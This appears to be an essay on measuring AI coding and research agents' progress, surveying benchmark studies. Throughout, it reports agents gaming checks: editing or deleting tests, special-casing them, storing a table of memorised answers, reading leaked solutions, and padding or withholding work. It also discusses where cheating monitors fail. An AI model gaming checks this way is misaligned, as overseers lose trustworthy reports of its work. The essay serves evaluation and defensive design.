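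A protected copy of the tests reveals when tests have been deleted, but it doesn't catch a program that returns memorised answers, because that program passes all the original tests.

An agent that chooses easy items may repair 35 of 40 failures and report the count accurately. The work then looks nearly finished, even though the user asked for repairs because of the five that remain. Starting with easy items is often sensible, so a reader can't tell from the count whether the agent is saving the hard ones for later or avoiding them.

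An agent that inflates the backlog can make the count fall by 160 without repairing anything. The task is then 80% done as measured by the fraction of failures cleared. The observer can't simply forbid additions, because writing new tests and splitting a large job into smaller ones are good practice.

The agent that holds back finished work produces a correct program but wastes 240 steps. Its repairs are ready at step 60, but at step 180 the count is 20, and an observer would estimate that another 120 steps of work remain.

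An agent can shape the curve by inflating the backlog or by holding work back. An observer who trusted smooth curves would prefer a run that did either to the refactoring described earlier, which succeeded honestly even though its count rose from 40 to 90 along the way. A steady fall is therefore evidence of steady work only if the agent controls neither what enters the list nor when results appear. The experiments below concern deleted tests, memorised answers and leaked solutions, and do not measure inflated backlogs or withheld work.

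### How often agents exploit tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created tasks that no honest agent can pass, so that they could measure cheating without judging each case. They took short programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and repairs to real projects from SWE-bench, then changed the tests to contradict the written description. In some tasks they changed one expected value, for example from 2 to 3, and in others they added a test that contradicts an existing one. They instructed agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so every pass counts as cheating.

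GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks with one altered value, but only 2.9% of the corresponding puzzles. It passed 54% of the repair tasks with contradictory tests. On those tasks, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including code that treats the tests as special cases.

Some of the impossible tasks are also defective because their changed test files are broken, and some of those files do not compile. For this reason, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study that used the benchmark, left out 54 of the 348 repair tasks with one altered value and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests. An agent can fail such a task for reasons unrelated to its honesty.

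Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied programs that agents write from scratch, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second suite that combined the same features as a real user would. The gap between the two pass rates is

Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed).

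Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so a count of visible failures would have approached zero whether or not the program worked. The gap also tended to widen with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

In one run, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler instead wrote a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

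Zhao and colleagues call Δ the reward hacking gap, but most of it comes from less deliberate failures. One database program handled each type of query correctly on its own and passed every visible test, but passed only 35% of the held-out tests because its parts did not share the information they needed. This is not quite gaming, but the effect is the same for an observer, since the count reaches zero even though the database doesn't work.

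*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder containing the solution and the grading tests to each of 89 terminal tasks. A note in the folder explained what the files were for, and software recorded every access to them. The table shows the share of runs in which an agent opened or changed the solution or test files.

| Instruction about shortcuts | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
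|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| Avoid unintended solutions | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Don't read this folder | 0% | 16.3% |

Using the folder isn't always deceptive, especially without an instruction. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had found the reference solution in the tests and offered to start again without it. In half of the runs where an agent used the folder despite the general warning, it first did so in the first quarter of the run. All later readings in those runs may therefore rest on a leaked answer.

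Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test, so a rate measured in one environment is a poor guide to how a model will behave in another. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on two other benchmarks. The models cheated on 78–100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench but on at most 2% in EvilGenie, another test of coding agents. Of the four, GLM-5.2 used the planted folder most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

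Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined agents' passing runs on ordinary benchmarks. They used language models as judges and confirmed a violation only if the record showed how the agent bypassed the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. Agents most often did this by finding the official solution in the project's recorded history. These are their results for SWE-bench Pro, a collection of longer programming tasks.

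| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The recent falls are large, and differences between tasks don't fully explain them. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67%. But Luo and colleagues did not give all the models the same access to project histories or the internet, so the table doesn't show how much of the fall comes from changes in the models and how much from changes in their opportunities to commit violations. Zero violations in 96 tasks is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

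### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

METR (2026) ran into the same problem in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

Counting these attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, and concluded from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

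A time horizon measures a model's ability rather than its progress within a run, but it also depends on automatic checks. In this case, the choice of which passes to accept as valid changed the estimate more than twentyfold.

In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked.

### Checks that are wrong

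Faulty tests can also make a count misleading. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of the official solution that a correct program doesn't need. One test required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description omitted.

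OpenAI chose these problems because models often failed them, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500 problems in the collection. But the faulty ones among those it chose still make up about 16% of the collection.

When a test rejects correct work, an agent that does everything the user asked cannot bring the count of failing tests to zero, so it will appear stuck. An agent that special-cases the test will appear to make progress. A pass can also be a warning sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included details from the project's later release notes. OpenAI concluded that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

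OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. Automated agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

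Some SWE-bench Pro tasks are too easy because their tests cover too little of the requested feature, so incomplete repairs pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the automated review put the figure at 4.1%. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of that score come from broken tasks, either because the tests were too lenient or because the models guessed, remembered or looked up what strict tests required.

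Faulty checks and gaming need different remedies. If a correct repair fails, or an honest but incomplete one passes, the test needs correcting, and restricting the agent would not help. Luo and colleagues distinguish the two by calling a pass "unearned" when the work doesn't deserve it, and a violation only when there is also evidence of deliberate exploitation.

### Checks that the agent cannot see or change

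Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero in the repair tasks that Zhong and colleagues studied. It also reduced honest success on the original tasks, because tests help an agent find out what is wrong. An observer can avoid this drop in honest success by giving the agent one set of tests and measuring progress with another, hidden set. In the compiler run, a hidden set would have exposed the table of stored answers immediately.

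Held-out checks make it more likely that a measure of zero means the goal is met, but only for the behaviour they cover. They don't help an agent finish within its budget. They also take a lot of extra work, since Zhao and colleagues needed an average of 93 held-out tests per task in addition to 59 visible ones. If an operator repeatedly uses the held-out results to choose between versions, those results become another target and lose some of their reliability as a check.

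Giving the agent better visible tests is a less reliable solution. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. It hardly changed on several other tasks.

Denying the agent write access to the verifier puts the reading back outside the agent's control. Zhong and colleagues found that read-only tests preserved honest success and worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. Read-only tests did not stop agents from writing special cases for the tests, so a count of zero failing tests could still be misleading.

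In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested a wider set of protections, including restricted file access, stricter grading and verification of individual steps, on 13 models. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). However, the models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, and Thaman expects stronger models to find subtler exploits. Cheating also rose sharply at the fifth step of a task, the first step that agents could not check themselves.

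Luo and colleagues found that a repair could block the recorded exploit but leave the leaked solution reachable by another route. They therefore ran new agents after each repair and judged the new passes by the original standard. No agent reached the protected information after the final repairs, though the evidence is limited to three case studies.

### Several measures and random audits

An observer could track test failures on a protected copy, the total number of tests, and how much data the program loses in use. A change in the total would reveal deleted or added tests, and measuring data loss would show whether the agent had avoided the essential repairs. Using several measures gives better evidence that a fall means less work remains. It doesn't help with a part of the goal that they all omit, and adding them into a single score would create a new proxy.

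Measures can also share weaknesses. Zhong and colleagues used language models to check run transcripts for cheating. The monitors caught 86–89% of cases in the puzzles, but only 42–65% in the more complicated repair tasks. Two monitors that each missed 40% of cases would together miss 16% if their misses were independent. Monitors that read the same transcript probably miss many of the same cases, so together they would miss more than that. Each extra monitor also adds false alarms.

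Auditing randomly chosen items gives direct evidence of whether work that passes a check is sound. Suppose the agent reports 40 repairs and 8 are fake. An expert who inspects 10 at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one fake. If only one repair is fake, the chance is 25%. Random audits are therefore likely to catch widespread gaming but often miss a single crucial omission, so an observer should always inspect the most important items as well. An audit can't reveal work that was never on the list or show whether the agent will finish in time.

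Audits mainly require experts' time, and experts disagree. Two researchers working with Luo sorted 39 passing runs into honest passes, violations and other unearned passes, and they agreed on 31. Small audits also leave a lot of uncertainty. Thaman inspected 50 runs in which the software had found no exploit and found none either, but the software could still be missing exploits in about 6% of such runs.

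### Less feedback, and permission to stop

Agents cheat more when they can keep trying. Across the models that Zhong and colleagues tested, allowing several submissions with feedback raised honest success on the original repair tasks from 80% to 83%, and cheating on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. Limiting feedback gives the agent less information with which to fit the checks, so the work is somewhat more likely to be done when the measure reaches zero. But it does not stop an agent from editing a verifier it has access to, and it may prevent an honest agent from finishing within the budget. In the website experiment described earlier, hiding the signup numbers did almost no harm, but the agent still learned whether each change had been accepted.

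Stricter instructions take less effort to add, but their effect varies by task. They cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on puzzles with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on the corresponding repair tasks. Letting the agent stop and report a faulty test worked better on those repairs, reducing the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. This option helps when a faulty test prevents the number of failing tests from reaching zero, because somebody can then correct the test. Until the test is corrected, the observer should keep counting it as failing. Otherwise, an agent could lower the count by reporting every difficult test as faulty.

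An observer can easily correct for an inflated backlog by counting the original items separately from any that the agent adds. In the repository, the original count would stay at 40 while the agent worked through its 160 trivial tests. Held-back work is harder to detect because every reading is correct and the final program is sound. The observer would have to compare the agent's unsubmitted work with what it has installed. Even that comparison could be misleading, since the agent in the long plateau also kept a large replacement module out of the program until step 260 because the module wasn't ready.

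## Open-ended tasks with no agreed metric

In an open-ended task, nobody has agreed in advance on how to test for completion or measure quality. A count of failing tests, by contrast, has an agreed target of zero, even if an agent can sometimes reach it by cheating. Which of the four conditions fails depends on what makes the task open-ended.

Sometimes the goal is clear but quality has no upper limit. A company that asks for an attractive website could always get a more attractive one, so there is no end value and the first condition fails. The company could accept any page that scores 8 out of 10, but that score would show only that the page is good enough for whoever chose the threshold.

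In other tasks, the goal is clear but its effects appear late. A company may want a program that many people use, but find out whether they use it only months after the release. During the run, an observer can check whether each feature works. These checks don't reliably show progress toward the company's goal, because all the features may work in a program that nobody wants.

In research, people often discover what counts as success while doing the work. A team that sets out to learn why customers leave may find it should have asked why they joined. Finishing one item on its list can add five others or make the whole list irrelevant. The third condition then fails, because a shorter list doesn't mean less work remains. The fourth is also at risk if the agent itself revises the list.

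### Notes that a judge can mark

One substitute for a test suite is a list of statements that a judge marks as true or false. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) calls these statements, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", grading notes. A language model reads the log of a conversation between an agent and a simulated user and marks each note several times. The most common mark is used, and progress is the share of notes met.

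Chong and colleagues also measure how quickly an agent makes progress. Suppose two agents each meet four notes in four turns. The first meets three in turn one and the last in turn four, while the second meets one in turn three and three in turn four. Both average a quarter of the task per turn. The area under the progress curve, which rewards early progress, is 2.75 for the first agent and 0.75 for the second. This calculation assumes that an agent never undoes a milestone, so it can hide damage, as the running maximum in *AgentBoard* does.

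The judge needs no access to the environment, so the method is easy to apply to many kinds of agent. This lack of access also makes the judge an in-band evaluator, and an agent that knows the notes could write a log to satisfy them.

The method depends most on who writes the notes and when. Chong and colleagues adapted theirs from existing datasets before the runs began. Those datasets already specified what the agent had to do in tasks such as booking flights and setting reminders, but nobody has such a specification for a new research question.

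Suppose a manager assumes that customers are leaving because the website is too slow, and writes ten criteria for an agent's investigation on that basis. The agent meets six of them, then discovers that the real reason is the price. The manager replaces the list with eight new criteria, of which the agent has already met two. Measured progress drops from 60% to 25% just after the agent's most useful discovery.

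Letting the agent rewrite the notes would be quicker, but the measure of progress would then depend on the agent's own account. A person could write the notes after the run, knowing what mattered, but they would be no help during the run and the writer might fit them to the result. A reasonable compromise is for a person to revise the notes at fixed points and keep every earlier version, so that an observer can tell a change in the notes from a change in the work.

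### An evaluator with stated criteria

Some qualities are hard to express as statements that are either true or false. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), Anthropic describes an attempt to grade the visual design of websites. One agent built a page from a short request. A second agent opened the page in a browser, explored it, scored it and wrote a critique for the first agent to use in the next version. The scores covered four criteria:

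- design quality, meaning whether the page feels like a coherent whole
- originality, including whether it avoids standard templates and the usual signs of AI-generated design
- craft, such as spacing, contrast and the arrangement of text
- functionality, meaning whether users can find what they need.

The harness's developer gave more weight to design quality and originality because the model already did well on the other two criteria. The evaluator also received sample pages with detailed scores, so that its judgments would match the developer's. The evaluator's score is therefore best understood as an estimate of how much one person would like the page.

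Each run went through 5 to 15 versions and took up to four hours. Scores generally rose, then levelled off while there was still room for improvement. Later versions were not reliably better, even with an evaluator tuned to the developer's taste. The developer often preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one.

Progress could also come in jumps. In one run, the agent's ninth version of a page for an imaginary Dutch art museum was polished but predictable. In the tenth, it discarded that design and built a three-dimensional gallery, with pictures on the walls and doorways between rooms. An operator who had stopped at the ninth version because it was good enough would have missed this change.

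The criteria affected the work as well as measuring it, because both agents read them. The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" pushed the pages towards a similar look. Even the first version of a page, made before the evaluator had given any feedback, was better than one made without the criteria, so some of the improvement came from better instructions.

Anthropic used a similar evaluator for whole programs, with the results described earlier. At first it was too lenient: it found real faults, then judged them unimportant and approved the work. The developer read its logs, looked for decisions that a person would have made differently, and rewrote its instructions several times. This is practical when a person can recognise good work on sight, but harder when experts disagree or nobody yet knows the answer. Even for these programs, the evaluator could not check everything. For example,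 it could not hear the music from a music program that the agents built.

### Better than last time

A simpler approach avoids scores and asks only whether each version is better than the one before. This can go round in circles. Suppose a judge prefers whichever of two designs wins on more criteria, and that three designs have these scores:

| Design | Clarity | Originality | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
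| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

B beats A on originality and ease of use. C beats B on clarity and ease of use, and A beats C on clarity and originality. An agent could go from A to B to C and back to A, and record an improvement every time.

Adding the scores into one fixed total, and accepting only changes that raise it, would prevent the agent from returning to an earlier version. But the agent could then get stuck with a poor design that no small change improves. The study of revised drafts found that a version that stops changing is no better as a sign of progress.

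*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes two problems with coevolution, a method in which programs improve by competing with one another. Researchers hope for an arms race that keeps producing better programs, but in practice the competitors may cycle through the same behaviours or settle into a mediocre balance.

Requiring each new version to beat all the earlier ones helps with cycles. In the example, C loses to A, so the agent would stay with B. This stops the false progress but doesn't help the agent find a better version.

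### Writing code and shipping it

Activity can be a misleading measure of progress, though operators are tempted to use it when the effects of the work appear late. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) shows this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared the two groups at several stages of production. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from automatic completion of lines to agents that work alone.

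| What the researchers counted | Amount relative to developers without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The number of commits rose by 180%, but the number of releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what the AI produces and this human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With that elasticity, and with the two inputs weighted equally for simplicity, output at one stage is

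Y = [½(A⁻³ + H⁻³)]^(−1/3),

where A is the AI's contribution, H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited A would raise Y to no more than 1.26.

Most developers want people to use the programs they release, so Demirer and colleagues looked at use as well as releases in four large application marketplaces. The number of new applications rose, markedly in Apple's App Store but hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra programs may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data fit both explanations.

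The study is observational, although developers in the two groups followed similar trends before adoption. It also excludes software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly. Still, anyone judging by lines of code would have expected a far larger effect than the study found on releases. Simulated users, like those in the website experiment, could provide an earlier signal, but only if they behave like real ones.

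### Research that nobody could score in advance

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks where finding out what would count as a good answer was part of the work. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results as if reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when data in tables has changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer be reliable.

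Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The runs went well by any count of activity, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

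The study of tables shows why a shrinking list of possibilities can be misleading. The agent rejected all six approaches it considered in the first 14 hours, based on small experiments with artificial changes to the data. Eliminating suspects was real progress in the search for a faulty commit because each test was reliable, but these experiments were too weak to rule anything out. The agent then argued that no approach of this kind could work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". It never changed direction, although it had 110 hours left before the original deadline.

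The agents also had a score from a separate copy of the model, which reviewed each draft using the conference's form and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. Like the bare count in PushBench, the score correctly showed that the work was unfinished but not what to do next. The reviews mentioned many of the faults that the human experts found most serious, but listed them among minor ones. It is also unclear how well the reviewer could judge quality, because it never saw a paper that deserved acceptance.

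Kirgis and colleagues repeated the study of tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness. That agent found a real dataset to work with, but its paper had most of the same weaknesses. The evidence is still thin because there were only two questions, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Several of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they disclose that this could have influenced the study. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time.

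### Research with a target

In August 2026, a month after that study first appeared, another group reported much better results with the same model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. They included deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and inventing facts. Each behaviour had three to five public benchmarks, and for each benchmark the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a new training method closed:

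c = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. The agents therefore had to improve on every benchmark. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

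Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours, and could read one another's results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor before a separate program scored it. The best method for each of the ten behaviours also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. These methods usually reduced bad behaviour in simulated conversations too.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours the researchers worked on, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas and because the agents' result for each behaviour is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

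Cheating was uncommon. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method.

### How much does the metric explain?

The two studies used the same model, so model ability cannot explain the difference in results. The metric probably explains much of it. The agents that had it could try about 150 methods per behaviour and discard the bad ones, while Kirgis's agents had no dependable way to tell whether a change of direction had helped.

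But the studies differed in other ways too. Chen's agents could finish an experiment in half an hour, and they worked on problems with established solutions. On the problem of giving in to users' beliefs, 98% of their methods were variations on one known technique. The agents closed 29.4% of the gap on this problem with the literature review and 20.7% without it. In a separate comparison, they closed 23.3% when they could read one another's results and 17.1% when they couldn't. These comparisons used one run per condition, so they are only suggestive.

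The standard of success also differed. Chen's agents had to beat an untrained model and some untested human ideas, whereas Kirgis's agents had to write a paper that specialists considered original and convincing. Nobody asked conference reviewers to grade the methods Chen's agents found. A fairer test would give the same agents the same question twice, once with a benchmark and once without.

People had also done some of the hardest work before Chen's agents started, by deciding which behaviours mattered, building benchmarks for them and checking that the benchmarks were sound. This preparation was essential because agents that worked towards only one benchmark found methods that did not work on others. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks and agents search for methods. They warn that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.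 *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the danger that neither people nor agents will notice errors in such research, leaving everyone wrongly confident of success.

### When getting closer is the wrong direction

Lehman and Stanley object to measured targets for a different reason. They argue that rewarding closeness to an ambitious goal can prevent a search from reaching it, because the necessary intermediate steps may look like failures.

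They tested this with a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network controlled the robot, and an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly selected the networks with the best scores and made altered copies of them. In one version, the score was how close the robot finished to the goal. In another, called novelty search, it was how far the robot finished from the places where other robots had ended up:

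ρ(x) = (1/k) × [d(x, μ₁) + … + d(x, μₖ)].

Here x is the robot's final position, μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest final positions of other robots, and d is the distance between two positions. A third version gave random scores. The harder maze had dead ends that led close to the goal, and in a further test the researchers removed two of its outer walls.

| What the search rewarded | Harder maze solved | Solved with two walls removed |
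|---|---|---|
| Finishing close to the goal | 3 of 40 runs | 2 of 100 runs |
| Finishing somewhere new | 39 of 40 runs | 5 of 100 runs |
| Nothing (random scores) | 4 of 40 runs | not tested |

In the harder maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than chance because the search kept returning to the dead ends. Novelty search gave no reward for ending in the same dead end again, so the robots spread through the maze until one reached the goal. In an easier maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials.

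Closeness to the goal misled the search because it ignored the maze's walls. The length of the shortest open route would have been a much better guide, but calculating it requires a map of the maze. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that measured closeness becomes less informative as the goal becomes more ambitious. This seems right for research, where nobody knows in advance which routes lead to the goal.

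The results with two walls removed show the main weakness of novelty search. A robot could always find somewhere new by wandering outside the maze, which taught it nothing about reaching the goal. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) likewise notes that the method gets lost when a task has few restrictions. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) addresses the problem by rewarding performance as well as novelty.

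Someone also has to decide which differences count as new. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley chose the robot's final position. *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that this choice makes the whole search depend on the beliefs of the person who sets it up. The choice would be harder for a research agent, since almost any two papers differ in some way.

Novelty alone doesn't show that work is useful. The agent that judged its own work on a web service kept producing new analyses, but the service attracted no more visitors. Chen and colleagues tried accepting only methods that a language model rated novel enough. In the simulated conversations, the winning method did much better at reducing power-seeking but worse at stopping the model from giving in to users. Novelty is a reasonable way to choose what to try next, but an observer needs another way to check whether the attempt worked. Lehman and Stanley's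 own program checked every robot against the goal to determine when to stop.

### What an observer can still check

Open-ended tasks often have parts with clear criteria for completion. In Anthropic's harness for building programs, the two agents agreed before each stage on what would count as finished, and the stage failed if it fell below the minimum for any criterion. In research, such parts include running a specified experiment and keeping a paper within the page limit. Both papers in Kirgis's study ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine. A simple program could have caught this error, which would have led NeurIPS to reject the papers without review.

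An observer can also count the questions an agent has settled, if somebody records each question beforehand along with the result that would settle it. Chen's agents had to describe each method before training, and the software prevented them from changing the description once they saw the result. The test must also be large enough to settle the question. An approach that works on 30% of datasets will still fail on all five datasets in a random sample about 17% of the time. With 20 datasets, that chance falls below 0.1%. The number of settled questions shows how much the agent has learned, but not how much is left to learn, since each answer may raise new questions.

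Rerunning an experiment can show whether its result is real, but not whether it matters. Reruns would expose most of the cheating in Chen's study, where the agents tried to get a high score by chance. Kirgis's agents supplied code to reproduce every result in their two papers, but the reviewers rejected both.

Spending is the easiest thing to check and limit, but a single limit for the whole project may not be enough. The two Claude agents left more than half of their model budgets unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol used all of its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing when nearly 100 hours remained. Separate limits for exploring, testing and writing would have preserved some money for later stages. They would also let a person regularly review what the agent has settled and decide whether the next stage is worth paying for.
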